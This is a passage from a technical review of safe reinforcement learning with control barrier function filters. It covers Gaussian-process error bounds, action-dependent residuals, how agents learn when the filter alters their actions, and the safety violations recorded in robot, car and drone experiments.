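
For a square with sides of length 2 and a grid spacing of 0.01, M is at most 201², or about 40,000. With δ = 0.05, √β is 5.2. A grid ten times finer raises √β to 6.0. In 12 dimensions, √β is 11.5 at the original spacing. These values replace k_δ = 2 and apply to one component of the residual. Bounding several components requires dividing δ among them.

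The theorem assumes that d is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the chosen kernel and that the measurement noise is Gaussian and independent. It also requires a limit on the slope of d, which can come from physical knowledge or be derived from the kernel, in which case it holds with high probability. The assumption about the kernel is the hardest to check. If the chosen kernel implies that residuals vary slowly, but the real ones vary quickly, σ will be too small between data points and the bound can fail. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) presents a way to derive hyperparameters from prior knowledge and uses simulations to examine how badly chosen ones affect the bound.

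An older family of bounds treats d as a fixed function instead of a random draw. It assumes that d belongs to the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a set of functions built from the kernel, and that its norm in that space is at most a known number B. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, use such a bound, in which the error is at most β σ with

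β = √(2B² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

Here N is the number of data points and κ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much N measurements can reveal about the function. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, β is at least 540, and no useful filter could keep a margin of 540 standard deviations. Lederer and colleagues report that researchers typically replace these constants with heuristic values with no theoretical basis. They also object that the set of permitted functions is unnecessarily small. With the popular squared-exponential kernel, it contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth.

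These bounds can also be used earlier in the design. In *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020) compute the barrier function itself from the learned model and its error bound, rather than tightening the condition on a given h. They obtain a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe, and use a jet engine as their example.

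### When the residual depends on the action

All the bounds for d(s) assume that the residual depends only on the state, but in the pendulum task of Cheng and colleagues it also depends on the torque. The simulated pendulum has mass m = 1 and length l = 1, while the nominal model uses 1.4 for both. A torque u changes the angular velocity by 3/(ml²) · u · Δt in one step. The factor 3/(ml²), called the *input gain*, is 3 for the simulated pendulum but 3/1.4³ = 1.09 for the nominal model, so the simulated pendulum responds to torque about 2.7 times as strongly as the model predicts.

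Subtracting the two models, with gravity at 10 metres per second squared, gives the residuals:

angular velocity: (4.3 sin θ + 1.91 u) Δt

angle: (4.3 sin θ + 1.91 u) Δt².

A Gaussian process that takes only the state as input can learn the gravity term but not the torque term. At a control period of 0.05 seconds, the default in the Gym version of this task, the gravity term shifts the angle by 0.009 radians at the edge of the safe set. The torque limit is 15, so the torque term can shift the angle by up to 0.072 radians in either direction, eight times as much.

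The Gaussian process averages the different residuals it receives for the same state, so its prediction is right only for the torque that was typical of the data. Suppose the pendulum is at 0.9 radians, 0.1 from the limit, and the filter has usually applied a braking torque of −10 there. That torque shifts the recorded residuals by −0.048 radians, and the fitted mean treats this shift as an effect of the state. If the filter now evaluates a torque of zero, it predicts an angle 0.048 radians too low, an error of almost half the remaining distance. More data do not correct this error, because σ shrinks as points accumulate, however much they scatter, and the margin narrows around an average that is wrong for the torque being evaluated.

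The pendulum nevertheless stayed within its limits throughout the published training runs. Refitting on recent data may have helped, because the average then follows the current policy's torques. But the lemma cannot explain this result, because its premise about d does not hold in this task. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 objection to such models applies fully here.

The car-following task fits the assumption better because the nominal model of the controlled car leaves out a drag proportional to speed, which depends only on the state. However, Cheng and colleagues also add random noise to each car's acceleration at every step. The margin does not account for this noise because the deviation σ measures only uncertainty about the function d.

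### Learning the effect of the action as well

The direct remedy is to learn a correction to the input gain too, so that the residual has the form d₀(s) + D(s)a. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, do this in continuous time, with one Gaussian process for all the entries of f and g together. Castañeda and colleagues learn only the error in dh/dt, which is a single number however many components the state has. In both methods the mean prediction is linear in the action, while the deviation is

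σ(s, a) = √(vᵀ Σ(s) v), where v = (1, a)

and the matrix Σ(s) comes from the data. The margin now grows with the size of the action. The filter's problem becomes a *second-order cone program*, which is still convex and which standard solvers handle quickly.

A more honest margin can leave the filter without any permitted action. If the input gain is uncertain, a stronger action has a larger expected effect but also a larger uncertainty. Castañeda and colleagues derive a condition under which a solution exists. For a machine with one actuator, it is

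|w| > β σ_w,

where w is the estimated effect of the action on dh/dt and σ_w is its deviation. Otherwise, the uncertainty grows at least as fast as the benefit, and pushing harder does not help. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) contains a similar requirement, that the error in the learned effect of the action must not dominate the effect itself.

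In the pendulum example, the nominal gain is 1.09 and the true gain is 3, so an interval centered on the nominal gain must run from about −0.8 to 3 to include the true one. Because this interval contains zero, the filter cannot determine which way a torque will push the pendulum. Before any data arrive, a filter using this interval could guarantee safety only in states where the barrier condition holds without torque.

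The data must also cover the actions that keep the system safe. A car that only accelerates while the road is clear collects little data about its brakes, so its filter may have no solution when it reaches the vehicle in front. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda and colleagues, revised September 2024) presents an algorithm that continuously monitors the condition for a solution to exist. When the condition is close to failing, the algorithm applies an action in the best-known safe direction and adds the measured response to the data. The paper tests this on a simulated car with a target speed of 24 metres a second behind one travelling at 14, with an uncertain mass and rolling resistance and no earlier data. The region of states with a reliable braking direction expanded as measurements came in, so the filter still had a solution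 as the car drove on, a property called recursive feasibility.

Castañeda and colleagues prove that the safe set is forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. Their error bound holds for all states, actions and data sizes simultaneously, so the proof avoids the pointwise problem, whereas the guarantee of Dhiman and colleagues applies to one control interval at a time. But the proof relies on the strong assumptions that h is a valid barrier for the real machine and that the condition above already holds at the start. The theory also places no limit on the size of the action. A real brake has a maximum force, which may be too weak to keep the machine safe even when a safe direction exists.

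### Residuals belong to one control period

The residual over one control step is the difference between the nominal model's prediction and the observed next state. It includes errors from both the model's physics and its time discretization.

Even when an engineer knows a car's physics perfectly, a nominal model can leave a residual that depends on the action. The *Euler method*, for example, predicts the distance travelled in one step by multiplying the current speed by Δt. The real car also changes speed during the step, so with an acceleration a it travels an additional aΔt²/2. When the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, this residual is −25 millimetres for a control period of 0.1 seconds and −1 millimetre for 0.02 seconds. A Gaussian process trained at 0.1 seconds and used at 0.02 would therefore predict a correction 25 times too large.

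Dividing the residual by Δt does not solve the problem in general, because an error in the physics contributes a term roughly proportional to Δt, while the Euler step contributes one proportional to Δt². When both are present, data from a single control period cannot separate them. In the pendulum task, shortening the period from 0.05 to 0.02 seconds would reduce the angular velocity residual by a factor of 2.5 and the angle residual by a factor of 6.25.

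The filter needs an accurate map from one sampled state to the next, so it helps that one-step residuals correct errors in that map whatever their cause, including integration error. But the correction applies only to the control period used to collect the data and, in simulation, to the same physics step and integration scheme. Changing any of these requires new data, and until then the old σ can understate the prediction error.

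### Learning a disturbance on the derivative

Emam and colleagues put the unknown term into the equation of motion instead:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s).

Here f and g describe rates of change, and d is a property of the machine, independent of the control period. Emam and colleagues fit one Gaussian process to each of the n state components and take the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as the range of possible disturbances. Together these ranges form a box with 2ⁿ corners, and the filter enforces its safety condition at the worst corner. The result has the same form as before, with a margin of 2|∇h|ᵀσ in place of 2|p|ᵀσ, and the objection to pointwise intervals also applies. Their model of d also omits the action, but two of their tasks avoid the pendulum's difficulty. In one, the disturbance simulates the effect of a slope and depends only on the robot's heading. In the other,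 the model of the controlled car is exact.

The method needs measurements of ds/dt, but sensors usually measure positions. Dhiman and colleagues note that differences, (sₖ₊₁ − sₖ)/Δt, can approximate the missing derivatives if the interval is short. But a short interval amplifies noise. If each position measurement has an independent error with standard deviation ν, the error in the difference quotient has standard deviation √2 ν/Δt. A long interval averages over changes in speed within the step, which causes an error of about half the acceleration times Δt. For a sensor with an error of 1 millimetre and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the two errors are as follows.

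| Δt | Error from noise (m/s) | Error from the length of the interval (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 20 ms | 0.071 | 0.050 |
| 5 ms | 0.28 | 0.013 |
| 1 ms | 1.4 | 0.003 |

Their sum is smallest at about 24 milliseconds. Successive differences also share a measurement, so their errors are not independent, although the Gaussian-process equations assume they are.

One-step residuals have the same problem. The filter does not divide them by Δt, so the noise stays the same size, but the residual shrinks with Δt. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls in the same way.

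Measurement noise remains a problem without the Gaussian process. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan use a *disturbance observer*, which predicts the machine's state as it runs and calculates the current disturbance from the gap between the predicted and measured states. It needs no training data, and its error bound shrinks to zero as the sampling time T does. But it multiplies the gap by a/(e^(aT) − 1), where a is a design constant. This factor is close to 1/T for small T, so shortening T amplifies the noise in the measured state. The three researchers list measurement noise among the hardware limits on how short T can be.

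### Collecting data before the margin runs out

*Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) tries to start with even less knowledge, using a Gaussian process whose mean prediction is zero everywhere and no backup controller. As long as some action meets the barrier condition in the worst case, the filter uses the one closest to the proposed action. When none does, it switches to the action with the highest *upper confidence bound* on dh/dt, which is the action that would be safest in the best case. The measured response then either confirms that the action is safe or is used to correct the model. *Bandit* algorithms, which search for the best of several options with unknown payoffs, use the same principle.

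The method works only if learning is faster than the approach to the boundary. Suppose the barrier condition starts with a reserve ε, the reserve can shrink by at most L per second, and N measurements are enough to give the filter a solution again. All N measurements must fit in before the reserve is gone, so

Δt < ε/(L N).

The theorem in the paper prints this inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, since the accompanying explanation requires a high enough sampling frequency. The required N grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the reserve shortens the permitted sampling time by a factor of eight or more.

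Capone and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated car and quadrotor, both run by fixed controllers instead of a learning agent. The car's filter permanently regained a solution after about 6 seconds and the quadrotor's after about 2, and neither vehicle left the safe set. These runs used 100,000 measurements a second, 2,000 times the rate of a 50 Hz controller. In a further test with 100 starting states per setting, failures occurred at low sampling frequencies, but there were fewer than with random exploratory actions.

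The theorem assumes that noise in the measured derivative doesn't depend on the sampling time, so faster sampling appears to have no drawback. This assumption fails if the derivative comes from differencing successive measurements, because the noise then grows as the sampling time shrinks. With a sampling time of 10 microseconds, a position error of one micrometre produces a velocity error of 0.14 metres per second. A fast inertial sensor that measures acceleration directly would avoid part of this problem, but the theory requires the derivative of every state component.

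Other recent methods rely less on last-minute learning. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts from a set of controls known to be safe and enlarges it step by step, using kernel-based confidence bounds and trajectories observed at discrete times. *CAPSULE* (2026) fits a probabilistic model, affine in the action, offline before the agent starts training. It then builds barrier functions that include the model's uncertainty and corrects the agent's actions online. This avoids a first episode without data, but it requires offline recordings with enough braking and steering near the limits to show what those actions do.

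## What does the agent learn when its actions are changed?

When the filter intervenes, it replaces the action the policy proposed with a different one. The reward and the next state depend on the executed action, but the training algorithm can only adjust what the policy proposes. A designer therefore has to decide which action to credit with the result. This choice affects how quickly the agent learns and how the policy behaves if someone later switches the filter off. It doesn't affect safety during training, as long as every action still passes through the filter.

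### Which action to record

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to record a step in which the filter changed the action. The algorithm can store the proposed action with the reward that followed, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from that reward, or the executed action. It can also store two records of the step, one with the proposed action and the penalized reward, and one with the executed action.

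Whether to train on the proposed action or the executed one depends on the learning algorithm. *On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions drawn from the current policy, while *off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions chosen in other ways. Krasowski and colleagues expect on-policy algorithms to do better with the proposed action and off-policy algorithms with the executed one.

The wall example shows what can go wrong. Consider only the robot's approach speed, which the filter limits to 0.25 metres a second. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the filter reduces practically all of them to 0.25. After each step, a typical on-policy algorithm shifts the mean in proportion to

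(recorded action − mean) / variance × (result − expected result).

If the algorithm records proposed actions, the first factor averages zero, so an error in the expected result does not shift the mean on average. If it records executed actions, the first factor is (0.25 − 1.0)/0.04, or about −19, at every step. A result slightly better than expected then moves the mean sharply towards the limit, and a slightly worse one moves it sharply towards the wall. These shifts do not depend on whether one speed is better than another.

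Off-policy algorithms usually train a *critic*, a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after action a in state s, and then adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates. Training the critic on executed actions gives it correct data about how the machine behaves. But the filter blocks unsafe actions, so the critic has no data about them and its estimates for them are guesses. If the algorithm uses this critic to evaluate the policy's proposed actions before filtering, it may adjust the policy based on those guesses.

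### Why unsafe proposals can stop teaching the agent anything

Recording the proposed action avoids this guesswork, but the filter can turn different proposals into the same action. In the wall example, it changes both (1.0, 0.5) and (1.45, 1.10) to (0.55, −0.10). *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, so an accurate critic must give them the same value. For proposals beyond the filter's limit, the critic is therefore flat in the direction of the wall, and its slope doesn't indicate that a slower approach might be better.

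This matters most if the best action lies well inside the permitted set. Suppose the robot would do best to stop, but its policy always proposes 1.0 metre a second, which the filter reduces to 0.25. A proposal of 0.9 or 1.1 would have the same result, so an algorithm that follows the critic's slope gets no signal to change the policy, and the robot keeps approaching the wall at the highest permitted speed. Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated the effect for one state of a simulated quadrotor. They trained a critic and then updated a deterministic policy for 50 steps. The proposals never entered the permitted set, and the filtered actions still missed the best one.

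Random exploration helps, because some proposals may fall below the limit and produce different results. An inaccurate critic can also help, since its errors may leave some slope where an accurate critic would have none. The usual remedy is to subtract w‖â − a‖² from the reward, where â is the proposed action, a is the executed action and w is a weight. With w = 1, the penalty is 0.56 for a proposed approach speed of 1.0 and 0.42 for a speed of 0.9, so proposing a slower speed is better again.

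But the penalty changes the task, because the agent is now also rewarded for avoiding the filter's interventions. Krasowski and colleagues found that a penalty improved training on balancing tasks with a pendulum and a quadrotor, where safety and good performance largely coincide. Markgraf and colleagues found the same for an on-policy algorithm on similar tasks. However, when a robot had to take the shortest path around obstacles, the penalty made the results slightly worse. The best path runs close to the obstacles, where the filter is most likely to intervene.

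### A network that imitates past corrections

Cheng and colleagues address the mismatch by moving the policy to where the filter has been sending it. They argue that if a car's policy proposes to hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the path the car actually took. Their controller therefore adds all earlier corrections to the policy's output before filtering it. If i counts the policy updates, the executed action is

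πᵢ(s) + [u₀(s) + u₁(s) + … + uᵢ₋₁(s)] + uᵢ(s),

where πᵢ(s) is the output of the current policy, the terms in brackets are corrections from earlier rounds, and uᵢ(s) is the new correction.

In the wall example, the filter initially adds −0.75 to an average proposal of 1.0. In the next round, the controller adds this −0.75 itself, so the same policy output produces proposals spread around 0.25. About half of them pass the filter unchanged, so different proposals again lead to different rewards, and the agent can learn from the differences.

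Computing the exact sum would require storing every earlier policy and solving one quadratic program for each. Cheng and colleagues instead train a single neural network to imitate the accumulated corrections, using data from the latest round. The safety argument survives this approximation because the new correction still comes last. A performance guarantee does not. For the exact sum, combined with an algorithm called trust region policy optimization (TRPO), they prove that

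J(new) ≥ J(old) − 2λγδ / (1 − γ)².

J is the expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. δ limits how far TRPO may move the policy in one update, and λ is the largest average advantage that the new policy's actions have over the old policy's in any state.

Losing this bound matters little, because with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 it allows performance to fall by 198λ in a single update, which rules out almost nothing. It also applies to the new controller before the last correction, not to the controller that runs. Cheng and colleagues argue that this correction soon fades to zero, and on the pendulum their filter was indeed inactive by the end of training.

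Both filtered agents learned faster than the same algorithms without a filter. This comparison doesn't show how much the imitation network contributed, because no agent had the filter without the network.

### Differentiating through the filter

Emam and colleagues object that an inaccurate imitation network could mislead the agent, and that the learning algorithm still does not explicitly account for the filter. They instead make the filter part of the policy. The critic learns the value of executed actions, and when the algorithm improves the policy, it passes each proposed action through the filter before evaluating the result with the critic. This requires the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one, which software can compute from the optimality conditions of the filter's quadratic program.

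They tested this on a version of Cheng and colleagues' car-following task. The agent has to accelerate and brake as little as possible while the speed of the first car in the line rises and falls. Two baselines used the same filter without derivatives, one with an imitation network. Over ten random seeds, the differentiable filter reached good performance in far fewer episodes than either baseline. The baseline without an imitation network failed to learn a meaningful policy in several runs, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues' network helps.

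The advantage nearly disappeared in an easier task, driving a wheeled robot to a goal around circular obstacles. Emam and colleagues explain that the filter's corrections change smoothly in this task, whereas in traffic they can make the car brake or accelerate abruptly. In both tasks, the version that learned fastest also trained on short simulated runs generated with the nominal model and the Gaussian process. That version needs the reward function and the safety constraints in advance.

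The derivatives themselves may not explain the gain in traffic. For one active linear constraint cᵀa ≥ b, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal is the matrix

I − ccᵀ/‖c‖²,

which removes any change in the direction of c. The flat direction has moved from the critic to the filter, but it is still there. The controlled car has only one action component, its acceleration, so the derivative is almost zero whenever the filter intervenes. (The quadratic penalty on slack keeps it from being exactly zero.) A more likely explanation is that the critic learned from executed actions and no longer had to model the filter's abrupt corrections.

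Markgraf and colleagues obtained less favourable results with a deterministic policy. They compared a filter inside the policy with one the algorithm treats as an unknown part of the environment. The filter inside the policy was slightly better on a pendulum but clearly worse on the three other tasks, where several runs failed to converge. With an added penalty for the distance between proposed and executed actions, the filter inside the policy matched or beat the penalized version of the other filter on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. Emam and colleagues used a policy that samples its actions, so some proposals may have stayed within the limit and continued to provide a learning signal.

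For some on-policy algorithms, training is the same whether the designer treats the filter as part of the policy or part of the environment. These algorithms train a critic that rates only states, and they compute each update from the rewards, the state values and the probability of the proposed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, because these quantities are the same in both designs, the updates are identical at every iteration.

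### Learning the task apart from the obstacles

If a filter keeps diverting a robot around an obstacle, the critic learns to assign low values to the surrounding area. These values are useful while the obstacle stays in place but misleading once it has moved.

Emam and colleagues propose a small change, which they call modular learning. A critic normally learns by comparing its estimate for the current step with a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next step:

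Q(sₖ, aₖ) ≈ rₖ + γ Q(sₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁).

In the critic's update, the modular version replaces the next executed action aₖ₊₁ with the next *proposed* action âₖ₊₁. The current action must remain the executed one because it produced the recorded next state. The critic then estimates future rewards as if the filter would not intervene again, although the filter stays on throughout training.

The resulting policies were tested, without further training, in 200 new layouts with obstacles of different shapes, sizes and positions. The wheeled robot reached its goal in 17 per cent of the layouts after training with the ordinary differentiable filter and in 63 per cent after modular training. With the baseline without derivatives, it reached its goal in 21 per cent, so the differentiable filter, which had learned fastest in traffic, had no advantage here. A simulated quadcopter completed 52 per cent of new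 layouts after training with the differentiable filter and 69 per cent after modular training.

An agent trained with neither obstacles nor a filter did best in both tests, with 81 and 87 per cent. A developer who can train in an empty simulation may therefore not need the modular method. It is more useful when the training constraints are unavoidable, as when a drone has to stay close to a safety operator. Modular training also has a disadvantage in a fixed environment, because the critic doesn't account for detours that the filter will impose. The resulting policy may steer the robot straight towards a goal behind an obstacle, and a filter that checks only one step ahead can leave the robot stuck in front of it.

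### A reward term that reduces dependence on the filter

All the designs so far keep the filter after training. Yang and colleagues want to remove it, partly because noisy sensors make it hard to run a filter on a humanoid robot. Their method, CBF-RL, executes the filtered action during training and adds a term to the reward:

min(∇h(s)ᵀv̂ + α h(s), 0) + exp(−‖v̂ − v‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here v̂ is the proposed velocity and v is the executed one. The first part measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition. The second part grows with the correction, and σ sets how quickly. Both parts are zero if the proposal is safe.

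In the wall example, a proposed approach speed of 1.0 misses the condition by 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the value in the navigation experiment, the two parts come to −0.75 and −0.89. The second part cannot fall below −1, so it changes little between large violations, while the first part keeps falling as the violation grows. The experiment multiplies the sum by 100, which gives about −164. The agent can earn at most 20 per step for moving towards its goal, so the reward strongly favours safe proposals over progress.

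Yang and colleagues trained agents to drive around obstacles in a two-dimensional simulation and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table gives the share of environments in which the agent reached its goal.

| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
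| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The reward term makes no real difference while the filter is on. When the filter is off, the agent trained only with the filter does worse than the agent trained with no protection. A plausible reason is that the unprotected agent lost reward when it collided during training, and so learned to keep its distance from obstacles. The filter prevented the other agent from colliding, so that agent lost no reward for driving at obstacles and didn't learn to avoid them.

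The table also shows that the agent's ability to manage without a filter comes mostly from the reward term. The combined method beats the reward term alone by only 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The filter helps more clearly when the motion is noisy. With random disturbances in training, the reward-only agent fell to 87.6 per cent and the combined agent, without its filter, fell to 91.7 per cent. The filter also sped up learning and prevented collisions during training.

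### How a penalty changed a drone's behaviour

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) found the same dependence in a different system, a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. The study used a predictive filter, which checks that a safe sequence of future actions exists, and the on-policy algorithm PPO, which stored the proposed actions. The full method filters actions, subtracts α times the squared size of each correction from the reward, and starts every episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe path. The table gives the average return without penalties, out of a maximum of 250.

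| Training | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Full method, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Full method, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Full method, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Full method, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

The drone could not follow the whole figure safely, because the permitted space was 5 per cent smaller than the path. This helps explain why the standard agent scored higher with the filter off. A small α gave good results with the filter and useless ones without it. At α = 10, the average return no longer depended on the filter. Even so, every agent broke the constraints when the filter was off, though less often with a larger penalty.

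An agent trained with a tuned penalty for constraint violations, but without a filter, achieved a return of 210 when tested with the filter on. The full method's return was only 2 per cent higher, but it reached 80 per cent of its final return in a tenth of the training steps that the standard agent needed. Each step took five times as long to compute, so the method saved only about half the computing time. On a real drone with the filter on, the full method scored 316 out of 375 at α = 1, compared with 312 for a standard agent trained with a violation penalty and 264 for one trained without it.

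### Humanoid tests without a filter

Yang and colleagues went further and ran a real robot without a filter. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation, with a policy that sets target positions for 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. For obstacle avoidance, h is the distance between a circle around the robot and a circle around the obstacle. For stairs, h is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser.

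On the real robot, a depth camera located the obstacles, and the policy changed the robot's velocity to avoid them even when the operator's command led straight into one. The robot also climbed stairs made of wooden pallets without camera input, relying on measurements of its own joints and motion. It climbed concrete stairs outdoors as well. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot succeeded with the policy trained with CBF-RL, but it caught a foot on a riser and stumbled with a policy trained without it.

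These tests show that a policy can learn to respect a barrier in conditions close to its training. They cannot guarantee that it will do so elsewhere, because nothing checks the barrier condition before the robot acts. The theorem that Yang and colleagues prove applies to filtered velocities, so it doesn't cover the trained network's output. Nothing corrects the action if the network responds badly to an unfamiliar state or the camera misses an obstacle, although a filter would not help with the missed obstacle either. Yang and colleagues' choices of h also leave out other dangers, such as falling over.

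The hardware tests have no reported failure rate. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. In the much simpler navigation task, the combined method without a filter failed in 7.3 per cent of environments.

### Does filtering lower the best performance an agent can reach?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that stays on need not permanently limit the agent's performance. The paper calls an action safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A *perfect filter* leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

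The proof compares an agent that can propose any action and relies on the filter with an ideal agent that chooses only among safe actions. The best achievable total reward is the same for both. The filter outputs only safe actions, so the first agent can't do better than the ideal one, and the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the first agent can match it. An algorithm that approaches the best policy in the filtered environment therefore also approaches the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training.

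The theorem also requires that every episode start in the safe set, that rewards be bounded, and that neither the machine's dynamics nor the filter change over time. The algorithm must be one that converges in ordinary environments of this kind, and it must still explore enough with the filter on. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. It is consistent with the quadrotor example of Markgraf and colleagues, where an optimal policy existed but following the critic's slope did not lead to it.

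Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car, with five seeds per method. Their filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can stop safely. The filtered agent matched an unfiltered one when driving to a goal among pillars, and did better when circling at speed inside a walled square. The fallback policy had needed a separate 2 million training steps, 20 times the number allotted to the goal task.

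A discrete-time barrier filter is usually stricter than a perfect one. The robot 5 centimetres from the wall can stop at once, so with a control period of 0.02 seconds it could safely approach at up to 2.5 metres a second. With η = 0.1, the filter allows only 0.25 metres a second. Oh and colleagues' argument still applies if the filter is fixed and always finds a permitted action, but it guarantees only the best performance achievable with the permitted actions. However long it trains, the robot may have to take longer to reach a goal beside the wall than it would with a perfect filter.

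Cheng and colleagues refit their filter's Gaussian process after each episode, so the filter also changes during training. The filter may block an action early on and allow it later, when the margin has narrowed. The convergence part of the theorem does not apply while the filter is changing, and the agent has to keep adapting to the changes.

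## What safety violations were recorded during training?

Cheng et al., Emam et al. and Zhao et al. all trained agents behind a filter and recorded no violations. Yang et al. show training curves without violations but give no count. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) report that a four-legged robot sometimes failed even with its filter on. All of these agents trained in simulation.

The filters of Cheng and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues enforce the discrete-time barrier condition. The others enforce the continuous-time condition, which Cinun and Hu combine with a prediction of whether the robot can still stop.

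### The pendulum and the line of cars

In 2019, Cheng and colleagues ran TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm, with and without their filter. For the pendulum, they plotted the largest angle in each training episode. It never exceeded the limit of 1 radian with the filter, but both algorithms went far beyond the limit during training without it.

The filter intervened most at the beginning of training. In a typical run with the first policy, the pendulum leaned almost to the limit and stayed there, because the untrained policy kept outputting bad torques and the filter made only the smallest correction needed to keep the state safe. With the last policy, the pendulum quickly returned to upright.

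The car-following task was harder because each car's acceleration included random noise and the filter's model of the other drivers was wrong. For example, the model underestimated by about 10 per cent how strongly they braked in response to a small gap. Even so, the filtered car always kept the required 2 metres from its neighbours. Without the filter, almost all trials included collisions, even late in training.

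DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, with or without the filter, yet its filtered version had no violations either. This is the paper's best evidence that the filter itself prevents violations, because a good policy cannot explain the result.

The simulated cars, however, could brake about ten times as hard as a road car. The paper's appendix gives an acceleration limit of 100 metres per second squared in either direction. With such strong brakes, a filter will rarely lack a safe action. The paper also doesn't report how many random seeds the results cover, so readers cannot calculate a violation rate from the absence of violations.

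Emam and colleagues recorded no violations when they trained four variants of their method, with ten seeds each, on their wheeled-robot and car-following tasks. In the car-following task, the minimum distance was 3.5 metres, and the other cars responded 10 per cent more strongly to their own commands than the filter's model predicted.

All four variants, including the two baselines, used the filter, so the comparison shows which variant learned fastest but not how many violations the filter prevented. An agent that seldom came near an obstacle might have had no violations even without the filter. The unfiltered runs of Cheng and colleagues suggest that the cars did need it, but there is no such comparison for the wheeled robot.

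The safety claim also depends more on the absence of recorded violations in the car task than in the robot task, because it has less theoretical support there. A car's acceleration changes its speed first and its distance from other cars only later. Emam and colleagues handled this delay by adding a second barrier condition on top of the first, but left the proof for future work.

### Zero cost in Safety Gym

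Zhao and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal or push a box to it without entering dangerous areas. They built eight versions with one or four obstacles of different sizes and ran training with five random seeds on each. Some obstacles were *hazards*, circles on the ground that the robot can enter but shouldn't, and others were solid pillars.

Safety Gym measures violations through a *cost*. At each step, the cost of a hazard is how far the robot has entered the circle, and the cost of a pillar is 1 if the robot touches it. The *cost rate* is the average cost over all of training. A robot that barely enters a hazard adds very little to this average, so the cost rate is not a count of violations, but any recorded unsafe step makes it greater than zero. With the filter, it was zero in all eight versions.

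Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for two standard methods that learn to respect such a limit: PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimization, which restricts each policy update. Both still did much worse, with cost rates between 16 and 94 per cent of the rate for plain PPO, which ignores safety.

One baseline was another filter, which predicts the next cost with a linear model learned from recorded data. Its cost rate was higher than that of plain PPO in five of the eight versions. Zhao and colleagues say this was because the linear model was inaccurate for the simulated robots and because the filter used the cost function directly, which left it with no safe action in some states. Their own filter avoided both problems by trying out actions in the training simulator itself and using a barrier designed to leave a safe action. A filter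 therefore achieves little if its predictions or its barrier are poor.

According to the paper's abstract, the filtered agent earned 95 ± 9 per cent of the reward that the three safe learning baselines obtained. The 95 per cent is an average over the eight versions, and the 9 per cent is a standard deviation, not a margin of error. The filtered agent's reward ranged from 108 per cent of plain PPO's, with one small hazard, to 73 per cent, when the robot had to push a box among four large hazards. The filter was probably not the only cause of the low figure, because the safe baselines reached only 72 to 91 per cent in that version.

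In another test, the four-legged robot had to reach a goal near one hazard. Over five seeds, the filtered agent again had no violations and earned the highest reward of all the methods.

These results took a lot of computing time. When the filter searched directions one at a time, each call took an average of 0.076 seconds for the simple robot and 0.46 seconds for the four-legged one. A real robot would keep moving during the search, whereas a simulation can be paused. At a control rate of 50 Hz, the search would last almost four control periods for the simple robot and 23 for the four-legged one.

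Searching three directions instead of ten cut the simple robot's filter time to 0.023 seconds, but in a test with four hazards the return fell by 26 per cent. The directions are independent, so a computer can search them in parallel. Zhao and colleagues also suggest replacing the simulator, which takes up about 98 per cent of the time, with a faster learned model, though that would introduce prediction errors.

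### Incomplete records and failures with the filter on

Yang and colleagues report that both filtered versions stayed safe throughout training in their navigation task. They support this with a plot, but give no table of violations or number of seeds.

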